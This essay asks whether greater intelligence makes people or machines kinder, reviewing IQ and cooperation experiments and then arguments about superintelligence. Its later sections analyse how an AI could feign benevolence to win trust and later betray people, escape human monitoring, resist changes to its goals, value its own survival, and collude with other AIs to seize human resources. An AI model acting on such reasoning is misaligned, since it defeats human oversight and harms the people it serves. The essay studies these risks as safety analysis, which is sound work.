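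There were more exceptions than he suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics before they publicly backed Hitler in 1924, and they later led a campaign against "Jewish physics". Oswald Teichmüller, whose ideas mathematicians still use, organised a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures in 1933. But Heisenberg never joined the party, and an SS newspaper attacked him for defending Einstein's physics. Whether he counts as a supporter depends on how one judges his wartime work on nuclear fission for the German army.

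Persecution explains much of the rest. In April 1933 the government began dismissing Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. The economist Fabian Waldinger estimates in *Quality Matters* (2010) that about 18 percent of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts. Albert Einstein, Max Born and Emmy Noether were among the scientists who went into exile. Jewish scientists had strong reason to oppose the Nazis whether or not they were unusually good people, so their opposition is weak evidence about the effect of intelligence on morals.

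This also weakens Aaronson's claim that the Allies attracted great scientists by being more moral. The Allies deserve credit for taking in refugees, but many came because they had to. Enrico Fermi, who built the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago, had joined Italy's Fascist Party in 1929 and accepted a seat in Mussolini's Royal Academy. He left in 1938, after new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife.

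A fairer test would compare the most brilliant scientists with the merely competent among those the regime did not persecute. Aaronson offers no such comparison. Very few of the professors who could keep their jobs resigned in protest. Planck disliked much of what the Nazis did, but he remained head of Germany's main scientific society until 1937. Open resistance was dangerous, so silence is poor evidence of what a person believed. After the war, former supporters also had good reason to claim they had always disapproved.

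The historian Michael Kater found in *Doctors Under Hitler* (1989) that close to half of Germany's physicians joined the Nazi Party, a far higher share than in the general population. Doctors are a large enough group that this result does not depend on a selection of famous individuals. Many doctors probably joined to advance their careers, including by taking over the practices of Jewish colleagues.

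## Are more intelligent people more cooperative?

Cooperating with others is a higher standard of conduct than staying out of prison. Hall and Pinker also expected intelligent people to cooperate more, because cooperation often leaves everyone better off and intelligent people should be quicker to notice this. Laboratory games are a good test of this because the rules fix exactly how much each player can gain by being selfish. Whether the more intelligent players cooperate more depends largely on whether they expect to meet the same partner again.

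### One round or many

In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, neither player knows what the other will do, and each earns the following number of points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 2 points more if the partner cooperates and 1 point more if the partner defects. In a one-shot game, where the two play once and never meet again, selfish players will both defect and earn 1 point each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

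A player who cares about the partner may choose differently. If the player values a point for the partner at a fraction *a* of a point for themselves, then when the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if *a* is more than two thirds. When the partner defects, cooperating is better if *a* is more than a quarter. One-shot games are therefore a fairly direct test of concern for others, though some people may cooperate in them out of habit or because they misunderstand the rules.

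Repeating the game gives even selfish players a reason to cooperate. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them defects, and then defect in every later round, a strategy economists call grim trigger. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It equals the chance of a next round multiplied by the player's patience, which is how much the player values a point in the next round compared with a point now.

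A player who always cooperates can expect 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and the payoff when both defect.

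For example, a perfectly patient player with a 50 percent chance of another round each time can expect two rounds in all. Cooperating earns 3 + 3 = 6 points, the same as defecting, which earns 5 + 1 = 6. If the chance of another round is 60 percent, a player whose patience is 0.8 has a *w* of 0.48 and does better by defecting, while one whose patience is 0.9 has a *w* of 0.54 and does better by cooperating. Intelligence could therefore make people more cooperative just by making them more patient, even if they cared no more about their partners.

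Cooperation can still fail when *w* is above 0.5. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, both do best by defecting, so they need some way to build trust.

### Colleges, twins and truck drivers

The economist Garett Jones (2008) compared 36 experiments in which students at American colleges played the repeated prisoner's dilemma between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated more at colleges with higher average scores on the SAT, an admissions test that correlates strongly with IQ. They cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in the average score. In *Better Angels*, Pinker took this as a sign that a society may become more cooperative as it gets smarter.

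Jones, however, compared colleges rather than individuals. Students at selective colleges tend to come from richer families, and they may trust each other more because they expect to share social circles for years. Average cooperation could also be higher at selective colleges even if, within each college, the students with the highest scores cooperated least.

Smaller studies have measured the intelligence of the players themselves. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger (1999) had twins play 100 rounds against each other, and found a correlation of 0.31 between a pair's average IQ and how often both cooperated. But twins have unusually good reasons to treat each other well. In a 150-round game that Terhune reported in 1974, the correlation was only 0.1, which could easily be chance.

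In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) tested far more people, and they used 1,066 trainee drivers at an American trucking company rather than college students. The drivers took an IQ test made up of figure patterns, then played a one-shot version of the game in which one player moves first. Each player started with $5. The first mover could keep the money or send all of it to a stranger, who could then send back up to $5. The researchers doubled any money sent in either direction, so if both players sent $5, each ended up with $10. The drivers said what they would do in each role, and then the researchers paired them anonymously and paid them.

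Drivers with higher scores were more likely to send the money as first movers. By one estimate, a driver with the highest possible score was about 28 percentage points more likely to do so than one with the lowest. But sending the money was also profitable, since drivers who sent $5 got back $7.46 on average. Drivers with higher scores were also better at predicting how others would behave and more willing to take risks. After Burks and colleagues allowed for attitudes to risk and expected repayment, the estimated effect fell by a quarter, leaving only weak evidence that intelligence had a separate effect.

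The second mover's choice is a better test of concern, because the game ends there and the second mover loses any money sent back. Drivers with higher scores returned slightly more to partners who had trusted them with $5 (a correlation of 0.09) and less to partners who had sent nothing (a stronger correlation of −0.17). More intelligent drivers therefore distinguished more sharply between people who had helped them and people who had not. That is fair, and it discourages selfishness when people deal with each other repeatedly. But benevolence extends to people who cannot repay, and the higher scorers were less generous to partners who had given them nothing.

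All these correlations are small. The correlation for returning money to a trusting partner accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in what drivers returned. Patience predicted sending the $5 better than intelligence did, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.16 compared with 0.07. Patience should make no difference in a game that lasts a few minutes, but the patient drivers may have been following habits from daily life, where people meet again and a reputation for honesty takes time to bring benefits.

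### Groups sorted by test score

The clearest evidence that intelligence can increase cooperation comes from the University of Warwick in England. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016, final version 2019), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students a similar test of figure patterns. Two days later the students came back to play in separate groups, one with higher scores and one with lower scores. Nobody told them how the groups had been formed, and of about 100 students asked afterwards, only one or two guessed.

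The students played many repeated games, each with a new partner. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner. Two cooperators earned 48 points each and two defectors 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. With these payoffs, cooperation can last if *w* is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, far below the actual 0.75, so even a selfish player had a strong reason to keep a partner cooperating.

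Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Their rates then diverged until the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the low scorers about 40 percent.

Much of the gap arose because low scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points but risked losing 23 in every later round. Proto and colleagues consider this a mistake similar to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but forgets to apply it. Each mistake provoked the partner to defect in return, and the small difference between the groups grew large over dozens of games.

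If this explanation is right, intelligence should matter less when there is no temptation to resist. The researchers tested this with a game called the stag hunt, in which two cooperators earn 48 each and someone who doesn't cooperate gets 25, so nobody gains by abandoning a cooperative partner. Both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so, with no clear difference between them.

Proto and colleagues also lowered the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma from 75 to 50 percent. High scorers then cooperated about as rarely as low scorers, except in one session where the high scorers' cooperation rose. The researchers concluded that more intelligent players are "not unconditional cooperators".

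In theory, cooperation requires only an 8 percent chance of another round, but that figure assumes that the partner is willing to cooperate too. A player who cooperates with someone who always defects loses 13 points in the first round. With a 75 percent chance of another round, that risk is worth taking if at least 16 percent of possible partners would cooperate in return. With a 50 percent chance, at least 38 percent would have to. The high scorers cooperated less when the chance of another round was lower, as one would expect of people looking after their own earnings.

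Most groups outside the laboratory contain people of differing ability, and some sessions of the Warwick experiments did too. Higher scorers still cooperated more than lower scorers in these sessions, but both groups became more cooperative over time and their earnings converged. The more intelligent players did not enrich themselves by exploiting the others, which gives some support to Hall's argument.

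*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), a follow-up in Heidelberg, Germany, had 214 people play either in mixed groups or in groups sorted by intelligence score. Compared with players in the mixed groups, those in the low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percent less often in the first 20 games, and those in the high-scoring groups about 10 percent more often. Low scorers learned to cooperate from high scorers, and people in mixed groups earned more overall, but the high scorers earned less than they would have among themselves.

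High scorers in mixed groups also became harsher. After a partner defected, they were slower to resume cooperating than high scorers who played only with each other. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which less intelligent players make more mistakes in carrying out their strategies. As mistakes become more common in a group, players gain less from forgiving, and more of them turn to punishing strategies or defect all the time. On this account, intelligent people cooperate best with others who are about as reliable as they are.

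### Playing only once

Pinker hoped that intelligence would encourage cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. He drew on the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested that two perfectly rational players in the same position should reach the same decision. If each is sure of this, they are choosing between 3 points each for cooperating and 1 point each for defecting, so both should cooperate. Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and admitted that it was hard to see how to get people to think this way. In 2011 Pinker wrote that nobody had yet tested people of different intelligence in a true one-shot game, with neither player moving first.

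In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) reported an experiment with 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. The players sat in separate rooms, never met, and played one round with the payoffs in the table above (5, 3, 1 and 0). Of those who scored at or below the middle on an intelligence test, 53 percent cooperated, compared with 37 percent of those who scored above it.

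That is 20 out of 38 people compared with 11 out of 30, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. When the analysis used each person's exact score, each extra IQ point went with a fall of about 4 percent in the odds of cooperating, and chance was a somewhat less likely explanation. But almost everyone in the sample was of above-average intelligence, so the result may not apply to people in general.

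The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the lower scorers were kinder. Half the players made their choice in front of a blank screen, and the other half in front of a video of a young man playing the same game, who sometimes looked up at the camera. The man in the video could not see the players, yet 56 percent of them cooperated in front of it, compared with 35 percent in front of the blank screen. Nearly all the effect was among the lower scorers, though with so few people that difference may be due to chance. Kanazawa and Fontaine think that less intelligent people find it harder to understand that a choice is completely anonymous, so they act as if someone might find out. If so, the higher scorers cared no less about their partners and just understood better that defecting was safe.

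Experiments on careful thinking fit this explanation. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), the psychologist David Rand combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, that encouraged people either to follow their intuition or to think things over. People encouraged to follow their intuition cooperated about 17 percent more when cooperating could not benefit them, but there was no significant difference between the groups when it could. Rand suggests that intuition favours whatever usually benefits people in daily life, while thinking helps them see what would benefit them in the case in front of them. This is only indirect evidence about IQ, because thinking for longer is not the same as being more intelligent.

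### Giving to people who cannot respond

Even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player may defect for fear that the partner will. The dictator game removes that fear because one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept whatever is left. Anyone who gives money away does so without hope of return, at least from the other player.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Intelligence and Prosocial Behavior*, compared Chinese children of different ability in several games. According to Kanazawa and Fontaine, the more intelligent children were no more generous than their classmates in the dictator game, in a game where they could contribute to a group fund, or in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject an unfair offer and leave both with nothing. They were more generous in a complicated version of the ultimatum game in which the children swapped roles, so a child who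 made a generous offer might get one back.

The evidence from adults is more mixed. Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte (2007) had people play a game in which a group had twice narrowly failed to raise enough money for a common fund. Those who then gave more than their share were more intelligent than those who gave exactly their share. Millet and Dewitte suggest that intelligent people can afford to be generous because they can more easily earn the money back. However, generosity did not rise steadily with intelligence, since those who gave exactly their share were no more intelligent than those who gave less.

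*Angels and Demons* describes a study in which Corgnet and colleagues tested how inclined students at Chapman University in California were to reflect before answering. The more reflective students, whom the researchers called "mildly altruistic", were less likely to be spiteful but also less likely to care about equal shares. A mind without spite would be better than many human minds, but it could still harm people for other reasons.

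The best evidence that intelligence raises concern for others comes from outside the laboratory. In Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), the economist Oscar Erixson describes his research with Mikael Elinder on Swedish data. People who scored one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher on intelligence were 40 percent more likely to donate to charity, 31 percent more likely to vote and 14 percent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. If 10 percent of people with average scores gave to charity, about 14 percent of people with an IQ of 115 would. Elinder and Erixson used data on twins to reduce the influence of genes and family background.

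These are real choices, and the people who benefit from a donation usually can't repay it. Voting is also hard to explain by self-interest, since one vote almost never decides an election. But the more intelligent twin will often have the higher income, so a gift of the same size is a smaller sacrifice. Donors may also improve their reputation among friends. And giving to charity or buying a cleaner car requires knowing about distant problems and what to do about them. Intelligence might improve that knowledge without making people care more.

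### Concern or skill?

In the repeated games, intelligence seems to work mostly by making people better at seeing when cooperation benefits them and at sticking to it. In both Warwick and Heidelberg, intelligence did not predict how people played in the first round, whereas intelligent players should have cooperated more from the beginning if they cared more about their partners. When the Warwick researchers asked players whether they had cooperated because it felt right or because it made them feel nice, high and low scorers gave similar answers.

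Proto and colleagues also sorted some students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone had learned anything about the other players. The difference then mostly faded as less agreeable players learned that cooperating earned them more. Concern for others affected cooperation at the start, while intelligence affected it later, which is good evidence that the two are separate.

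No trait predicts behaviour in these games very well. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and six games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, and found average correlations between −0.18 and 0.26. Most of the traits that correlated with behaviour were ones expected to matter when a player can exploit someone. Even traits that directly concern how people treat others only weakly predict how generous they will be, so the lack of a strong link with intelligence is less surprising.

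Cooperation that depends on skill can still do a great deal of good, as trade does. But it is instrumental, meaning it lasts only while it serves the cooperator's own goals. The smarter players in these experiments often cooperated because the rules rewarded it, and they behaved differently when the rules changed.

### Knowing that the partner is less intelligent

In nearly all these experiments, players knew nothing about their partner's ability. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 100 people and showed some of them their own test score and their partner's approximate score. The payoffs and the 75 percent chance of another round were the same as at Warwick, so cooperation was still the profitable choice.

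When players learned that their partner had a lower score, their odds of cooperating in the first round fell by almost 80 percent, and their probability of cooperating fell by about 12 percentage points. The fall was greater when the scores were further apart. As a result, their partners earned about 2.3 points less in that round. The more intelligent players did not earn significantly more, so their behavior looks more like distrust than successful exploitation. They may have assumed that a less able partner would make mistakes, as the players in Heidelberg learned from experience.

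In another game, Lambrecht and colleagues found that more intelligent players came closer to bullying their partners. Two players earned nothing unless they agreed on one of two outcomes, which paid 48 points to one of them and 25 to the other. They could share the points fairly by taking turns. When players could see the intelligence scores, the odds that the more intelligent player would insist on the better share rose by about a third, and the less intelligent player got that share less often. Pairs also disagreed more often, so the more intelligent players gained little by insisting.

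The researchers then cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12, which left less for a player who gave way. Knowing the scores now did little to disrupt agreement, and the more intelligent players became more willing to concede. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that the less intelligent players had become less willing to give in, which made it less worthwhile to insist on the larger share. If they are right, the more intelligent players held back because their partners could refuse, and a partner too weak to refuse or retaliate would not have had that protection.

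## Why would intelligence restrain violence, and would the reasons bind a stronger mind?

Pinker, who argues that reasoning should make people peaceful, accepted in a 2011 essay that people can use reason to plan a war as easily as a peace, depending on what they want. He thought reason tends to favour peace when reasoners care about their own well-being and live among other reasoners who can affect that well-being and follow their arguments. People in that position have to give their neighbours reasons not to hurt them, and the same reasons then bind them not to hurt their neighbours.

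A machine might well care about its own survival. Pinker thought that anything that had lasted long enough to reason probably would. This is less certain of a computer, because engineers keep it running whether or not its program cares about surviving. But most goals are easier for a machine to reach if it stays switched on. The argument also requires neighbours who can hurt the machine, and that condition is harder to meet. A mind that nobody can hurt might understand the argument perfectly and have no use for it, because it never has to ask for its own safety and so never has to offer a reason that people could then apply to its treatment of them.

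It is unclear whether people should want a machine to care about itself. Hall counts self-interest as a useful trait, because a creature without it is hard to punish or reward. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, advise against building machines that value survival and resources for their own sake, since these goals could conflict with human well-being. Self-interest makes a machine easier to deter but also gives it more to fight over, so Hall's advice is good only while somebody can deter the machine.

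### The Pacifist's Dilemma

In *The Pacifist's Dilemma*, part of the last chapter of *Better Angels*, Pinker models violence as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means attacking. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show why peace is hard to keep. Each side earns the following.

| | Other side stays peaceful | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 5 | −100 |
| Attack | 10 | −50 |

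In Pinker's model, a side that attacks a peaceful neighbour gains 10 instead of 5, and a side that fights an aggressor loses 50 instead of 100. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both sides attack and lose 50 each, when they could have gained 5 each if neither had attacked. Pinker argues that violence declined because various changes altered these payoffs.

A state changes these payoffs by punishing aggressors. Suppose the penalty is 15, three times what a side gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. Victory is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, so peace is the better choice. A side that expects an attack would still rather fight, because fighting is now worth −65 and submitting −100. Pinker argues that the state also reduces this fear of attack, because each side knows the other will face the same penalty. He describes the state as a bystander with its own interest in limiting the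 damage. Law is the force this bystander uses against the fighters, and it works only if the bystander is stronger than they are.

Trade makes peace more valuable. If it adds 100 points to each side's payoff from peace, each earns 105 by keeping the peace and 10 by conquering its trading partner. The threat of attack largely disappears, because the other side would also be worse off if it attacked.

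Changes in people's feelings can have the same effect. Pinker imagines that 80 percent of what a man wins or loses in a fight is pride. Without pride, victory is worth 2 and defeat is worth -20, so peace is better than victory and giving way is better than war. He uses this to explain how the growing influence of women may have reduced violence. An AI might also lack pride, but the resources alone could make conquest worth as much to it as to a proud man, or more.

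Sympathy changes the payoffs most. If each side counted the other's gains and losses as equal to its own, peace would be worth 5 + 5 = 10 and attacking a peaceful neighbour 10 − 100 = −90. *Better Angels* argues that reasoning has the same effect, because it leads people to see their own interests as no more important than anyone else's. Equal concern for others is the only change on the list that amounts to benevolence, and the only one that would protect people who had nothing to trade and no police to turn to.

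### When one side is much stronger

Fox and Shulman considered in 2010 whether restraints like these would bind a superintelligence. They distinguished three ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour. A machine might cooperate because cooperation benefits it, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each was either insufficient or unlikely in a machine whose designers had not set out to make it benevolent.

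According to Yampolskiy and Fox, cooperation benefits an agent when others can reward it for cooperating or punish it for failing to. A machine far more powerful than people could escape their monitoring, resist their punishments and do without anything they offered. Laws would not restrain it either if it were stronger than the state that enforced them.

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the balance of power. Suppose two sides each hold 50 units of a resource. An attacker loses the equivalent of 30 units by fighting, whether or not it wins, and the winner takes all 100. If *p* is the attacker's chance of winning, an attack yields 100*p* − 30 on average, which is more than 50 only if *p* is above 0.8. Evenly matched sides would expect 100 × 0.5 − 30 = 20 from attacking, so both do better by keeping the peace, even if neither cares about the other.

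Now suppose one side would win 99 percent of the time and an attack would do it only 1 unit of damage. Attacking yields 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 50 for peace. The stronger side now gains more by attacking even though its goals haven't changed, and if it is more intelligent, it is more likely to notice the opportunity.

The stronger side might still not attack, because the weaker side could offer it a larger share. The stronger side would accept any division that gave it more than 98, and the weaker side would be better off agreeing, since it could expect at most 1 from a war. The two could then live in peace indefinitely, with the weaker side holding less than 2 percent of everything, and benevolence would have played no part in ending the violence.

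The same arithmetic makes good conduct hard to interpret in a machine that is still growing stronger. At a cost of 30, a selfish machine with a 60 percent chance of winning would keep the peace, and so would a kind one. People could tell them apart only after the chance of winning had passed 80 percent, when it might be too late. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that law and trade may be enough to regulate AIs of roughly human ability. In *Benevolence*, a short encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, Joshua Fox (2012) states that kindness to people is useful to an AI only while the two have roughly equal power.

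### Trade between unequals

Hall expected trade to keep working even after AIs became much more productive than people. He imagines a skilled worker who can make eight widgets an hour or four of the more complicated doohickeys, and a neighbour, Joe, who can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and they trade 12 of the widgets for the doohickeys.

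The skilled worker ends up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys. Making them alone would have taken 8.5 hours, 6.5 for the widgets and 2 for the doohickeys, so trading saves half an hour. Joe works 8 hours and gets 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours to make. Both gain when Joe makes the doohickeys because of what economists call comparative advantage. Joe is worse at both jobs, but he gives up only one widget for each doohickey he makes, while the skilled worker would give up two.

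Hall's arithmetic is correct, but it compares trading with Joe only to leaving him alone, and the skilled worker could also take what Joe has. A human conqueror would still need somebody to work in Joe's shop, but a program can copy itself. If it took the land and electricity that support Joe and used them to run a second copy of itself, it would gain eight hours of its own work a day (64 widgets), compared with half an hour (4 widgets) from trade.

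As the other party improves, trading with Joe becomes less valuable compared with taking over his resources. Suppose it becomes a hundred times faster at both jobs. Making eight doohickeys would now take it 72 seconds, and making the 12 widgets to trade for them would take 54, so a day's trade with Joe would save it 18 seconds. It might spend longer than that arranging the sale. Taking over Joe's resources would still give it a full day of work, now a hundred times more productive.

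Trade may protect people for a while in a way these figures leave out, because computers depend on people to make their chips, repair power lines and mine copper. A machine that attacked those people would soon stop running. Its restraint would come from this dependence, and would last until robots could do the same work.

### A long time to hide a crime

Hall also thought AIs would be more far-sighted than people because they need not die. He says people undervalue the future partly because their ancestors' lives were short, whereas an AI can expect to live in the world its actions help to create. He adds that an AI has more reason to fear being found out, since "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed".

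Patience helps people cooperate in repeated games, but only if the partner can still respond later, and a successful conquest ends the game. In the example of two sides sharing 100 units, suppose that the resource yields that amount every year, that an attacker still loses 30 units but only once, and that it values every year equally. Over ten years, peace brings 500 units and an attack brings an average of 1,000*p* − 30, so attacking is better if *p* is above 0.53, compared with 0.8 for a single year. The longer the attacker expects to live, the less the one-time loss matters, and the threshold approaches 0.5. A cautious machine would want better odds, but its long life would not give it a reason to keep the peace.

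Hall's point about hiding a crime is more persuasive, though it too depends on someone being strong enough to punish the criminal. Over a very long future, a powerful AI might meet a more powerful one that could punish it for mistreating people. That would be a reason for restraint, but equally a reason to stop any rival from appearing.

### AIs that police one another

If people are too weak to punish a superintelligence, other AIs might do it. Hall expected AIs to keep track of one another in much greater detail than people can, and to form communities that shut out cheats. He compared these communities to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A program called tit-for-tat cooperated first and then copied its partner's last move. It did well by cooperating with other programs that were willing to cooperate.

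This is the most promising of Hall's replies because it supplies a police force as strong as the offender, which people would lack. It requires many AIs of similar strength. Hall thought this likely because he expected a full decade between the first truly general AIs and ones significantly more capable than people, with no single group in control during that time. But he also feared that an early lead might make one AI far stronger than the rest. If it did, neither people nor the other AIs could police it.

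Even a well-matched community of AIs would need a reason to protect people as well as each other. The economist Robin Hanson offered one in 2009, in a passage that Yampolskiy and Fox quote. He wrote that when robots are vastly more capable than people, people will mostly care that the robots respect property rights. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could have a long and prosperous future. A robot that helped to rob people would weaken the law that protects its own property, and the weakest robots would have particular reason to worry that they might be robbed next.

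Yampolskiy and Fox reject Hanson's hope because nothing guarantees that superintelligent machines would obey the law. His hope also depends on the same law protecting robots and people. Suppose ten AIs hold 5 units each and people hold 50. If the AIs agree to divide the people's share, each doubles its wealth, and they can still strictly forbid stealing from other AIs. Human societies have often enforced law among their own members while denying its protection to outsiders, and the line between machines and people would be unusually easy to draw.

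The skills that would let AIs keep order among themselves could make them more dangerous to outsiders, as with the army of Genghis Khan. Hall hoped AIs would be able to prove their honesty by letting others inspect their programs. But a person has no program to show and could not check an AI's program without help, so this trust might develop only between machines. *The evolution of peace*, which uses game theory to study cooperation and aggression between human groups, similarly describes how the conditions that make peace possible also allow groups to fight larger and more destructive wars.

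### Kind dispositions that last

Someone known to be trustworthy can make agreements that a known opportunist can't. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1986 that people can therefore benefit from being disposed to keep their promises, including the occasional promise they would gain by breaking. The benefit depends on the whole disposition, because others would trust them less if they expected exceptions.

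An AI might have an advantage here because it could show, or even mathematically prove, that it was benevolent. In the plan that Yampolskiy and Fox trace to Hall, while AIs were still weak, people would deal only with those that could do this. The AIs would need human cooperation at that stage, so they would have a strong incentive to become benevolent. If people kept checking at every stage, the AIs might stay benevolent even after they became strong enough to break their word without consequences.

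Yampolskiy and Fox object that an AI would do better still by only appearing benevolent. It would gain people's trust and remain free to betray them. If its skill at deception improved faster than people's ability to detect it, a convincing show of kindness would do more harm than open indifference, because people would lower their guard.

The plan therefore depends entirely on how good the checking is. Checking looked more practical in 2007, when people could still imagine an AI as a program written line by line. The behaviour of today's systems comes mostly from billions of numbers set automatically during training, and nobody can read a system's disposition from those numbers. When people can't inspect each other's motives, they rely on a long record of good conduct, but a selfish machine waiting for better odds would have a good record too.

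### Valuing people for their own sake

None of these difficulties would matter to a machine that simply cared about people. Humans sometimes start cooperating for personal gain and end up valuing the other person for their own sake. Joshua Fox's entry links this change to Immanuel Kant, and Yampolskiy and Fox call it a Kantian shift. If intelligence made this shift more likely, a superintelligence might become benevolent even if its makers had not built benevolence in.

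Yampolskiy and Fox give two reasons not to count on intelligence making an AI benevolent. The first is that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, can pursue any goal its designer writes into its reward, and nothing in its intelligence favours goals that are good for people. The second is that such goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. That fraction is not the probability that an AI will have such a goal, though, because engineers don't pick goals at random, and most of them want their machines to be useful to someone.

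Their other reason is that a machine would resist changes to its goals. They borrow an example from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and knows that he would probably kill some if he took it. By the same reasoning, a machine that wanted only to count grains of sand would refuse to become kind, since it would then count fewer of them. Dung likewise expects that a superintelligence with goals bad for humanity would usually keep those goals, however good its moral judgement.

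A machine that started out benevolent would have the same reason to stay that way, but its makers would have to describe benevolence correctly. Yampolskiy and Fox warn that a machine that valued only human happiness might keep people passive by sending an electric current to the pleasure centres of their brains.

How much a machine would have to care about others to stay peaceful depends on what it could gain by attacking. In Pinker's dilemma, suppose one side values each of the other's points *a* times as much as one of its own. Peace is then worth 5 + 5*a* to that side, and attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 10 − 100*a*. Peace is better if *a* is more than 1/21, or about 5 percent, because the victim loses so much more than the attacker gains. But if victory were worth 1,000 instead of 10, *a* would have to be about 9.5, so the stronger side would have to care more than nine times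 as much about its victim as about itself. A slight fondness for people might prevent pointless cruelty but not stop a machine from taking resources it badly wanted.

### Cannon's reply

Lincoln Cannon, who writes about religion and humanity's technological future, responded to a talk by Fox in October 2010. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) agreed that people should engineer benevolence into superintelligent machines rather than wait for it to emerge, but he was less sure that it could never emerge by itself.

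Fox had argued from people's treatment of horses that the strong are kind to the weak only while they benefit from it. Cannon replied that the animal rights movement was becoming more influential. This is a fair correction, since horses can neither reward nor punish the people who campaign for them. But the campaigners act out of sympathy, so their movement is no reason to expect kindness from a mind that started without sympathy.

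Cannon also asked whether a machine with a simple goal could destroy the world and still succeed. A machine that wanted to make money would defeat itself if it eliminated everyone who used money. This argument holds for goals that need people, but a machine built to count grains of sand could do without them. His doubts about fixed goals are better founded. He pointed out that people and some computer programs have competing goals that shift with their circumstances. The story about Gandhi's pill assumes a mind that knows exactly what it wants and controls its own future changes. A machine with several conflicting goals might drift towards kindness, but unless something pushed it that way, it could just as easily drift away from it.

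Cannon thought evolution might push a superintelligence towards benevolence. He doubted that one could last if it was too inflexible to respond to the pressures that had made humans more benevolent, and he also doubted that a civilization could survive long enough to build one without becoming kinder. But builders kind enough to avoid destroying themselves could still make a mistake with the machine. The pressures on humans also came from other people. Someone who cheated or attacked their neighbours risked losing their help or being killed by them, and a mind that didn't need help or fear its neighbours wouldn't face that pressure.

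## How have intelligent societies treated those who could not fight back?

People in the crime studies and laboratory games often had selfish reasons to behave well, such as fear of the police or of a partner who could retaliate. A superintelligence might have no such reasons to treat people well. The closest human parallel is how powerful societies have treated animals and much weaker peoples. These societies had little to fear from their victims and little to gain by cooperating with them, but much to gain by taking their land, labour or meat. Kindness under those conditions is much better evidence of benevolence than peace between equals.

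### Animals

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or nearly eleven for every person alive. The figure comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization. The total excludes fish, which the organization counts by weight. It rose 1.85 percent that year, while the human population grew 0.87 percent.

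According to *Nine Food Production Patterns*, by the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, the number of animals reared for meat grew almost tenfold between 1961 and 2018, while the human population grew only about two and a half times. Meat production rose almost fivefold. The number of animals rose faster because poultry's share of production tripled, from 12 to 36 percent, and people have to kill many more chickens than cows to get the same amount of meat.

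Most of these animals live in factory farms, which confine large numbers of them in a small space. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 99 percent of livestock in the United States and 74 percent of land livestock worldwide are factory-farmed. The American figure is based on a national farm census. The world figure is much weaker. It comes from *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, in which Anthis and Anthis warn that it relies heavily on an institute whose methods are unclear.

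This growth happened while schooling spread and most countries became richer. Wealth is the most likely cause, since people tend to buy more meat when they can afford it. Intelligence helped meet that demand, because breeders, vets and engineers worked out how to raise tens of thousands of birds in one shed.

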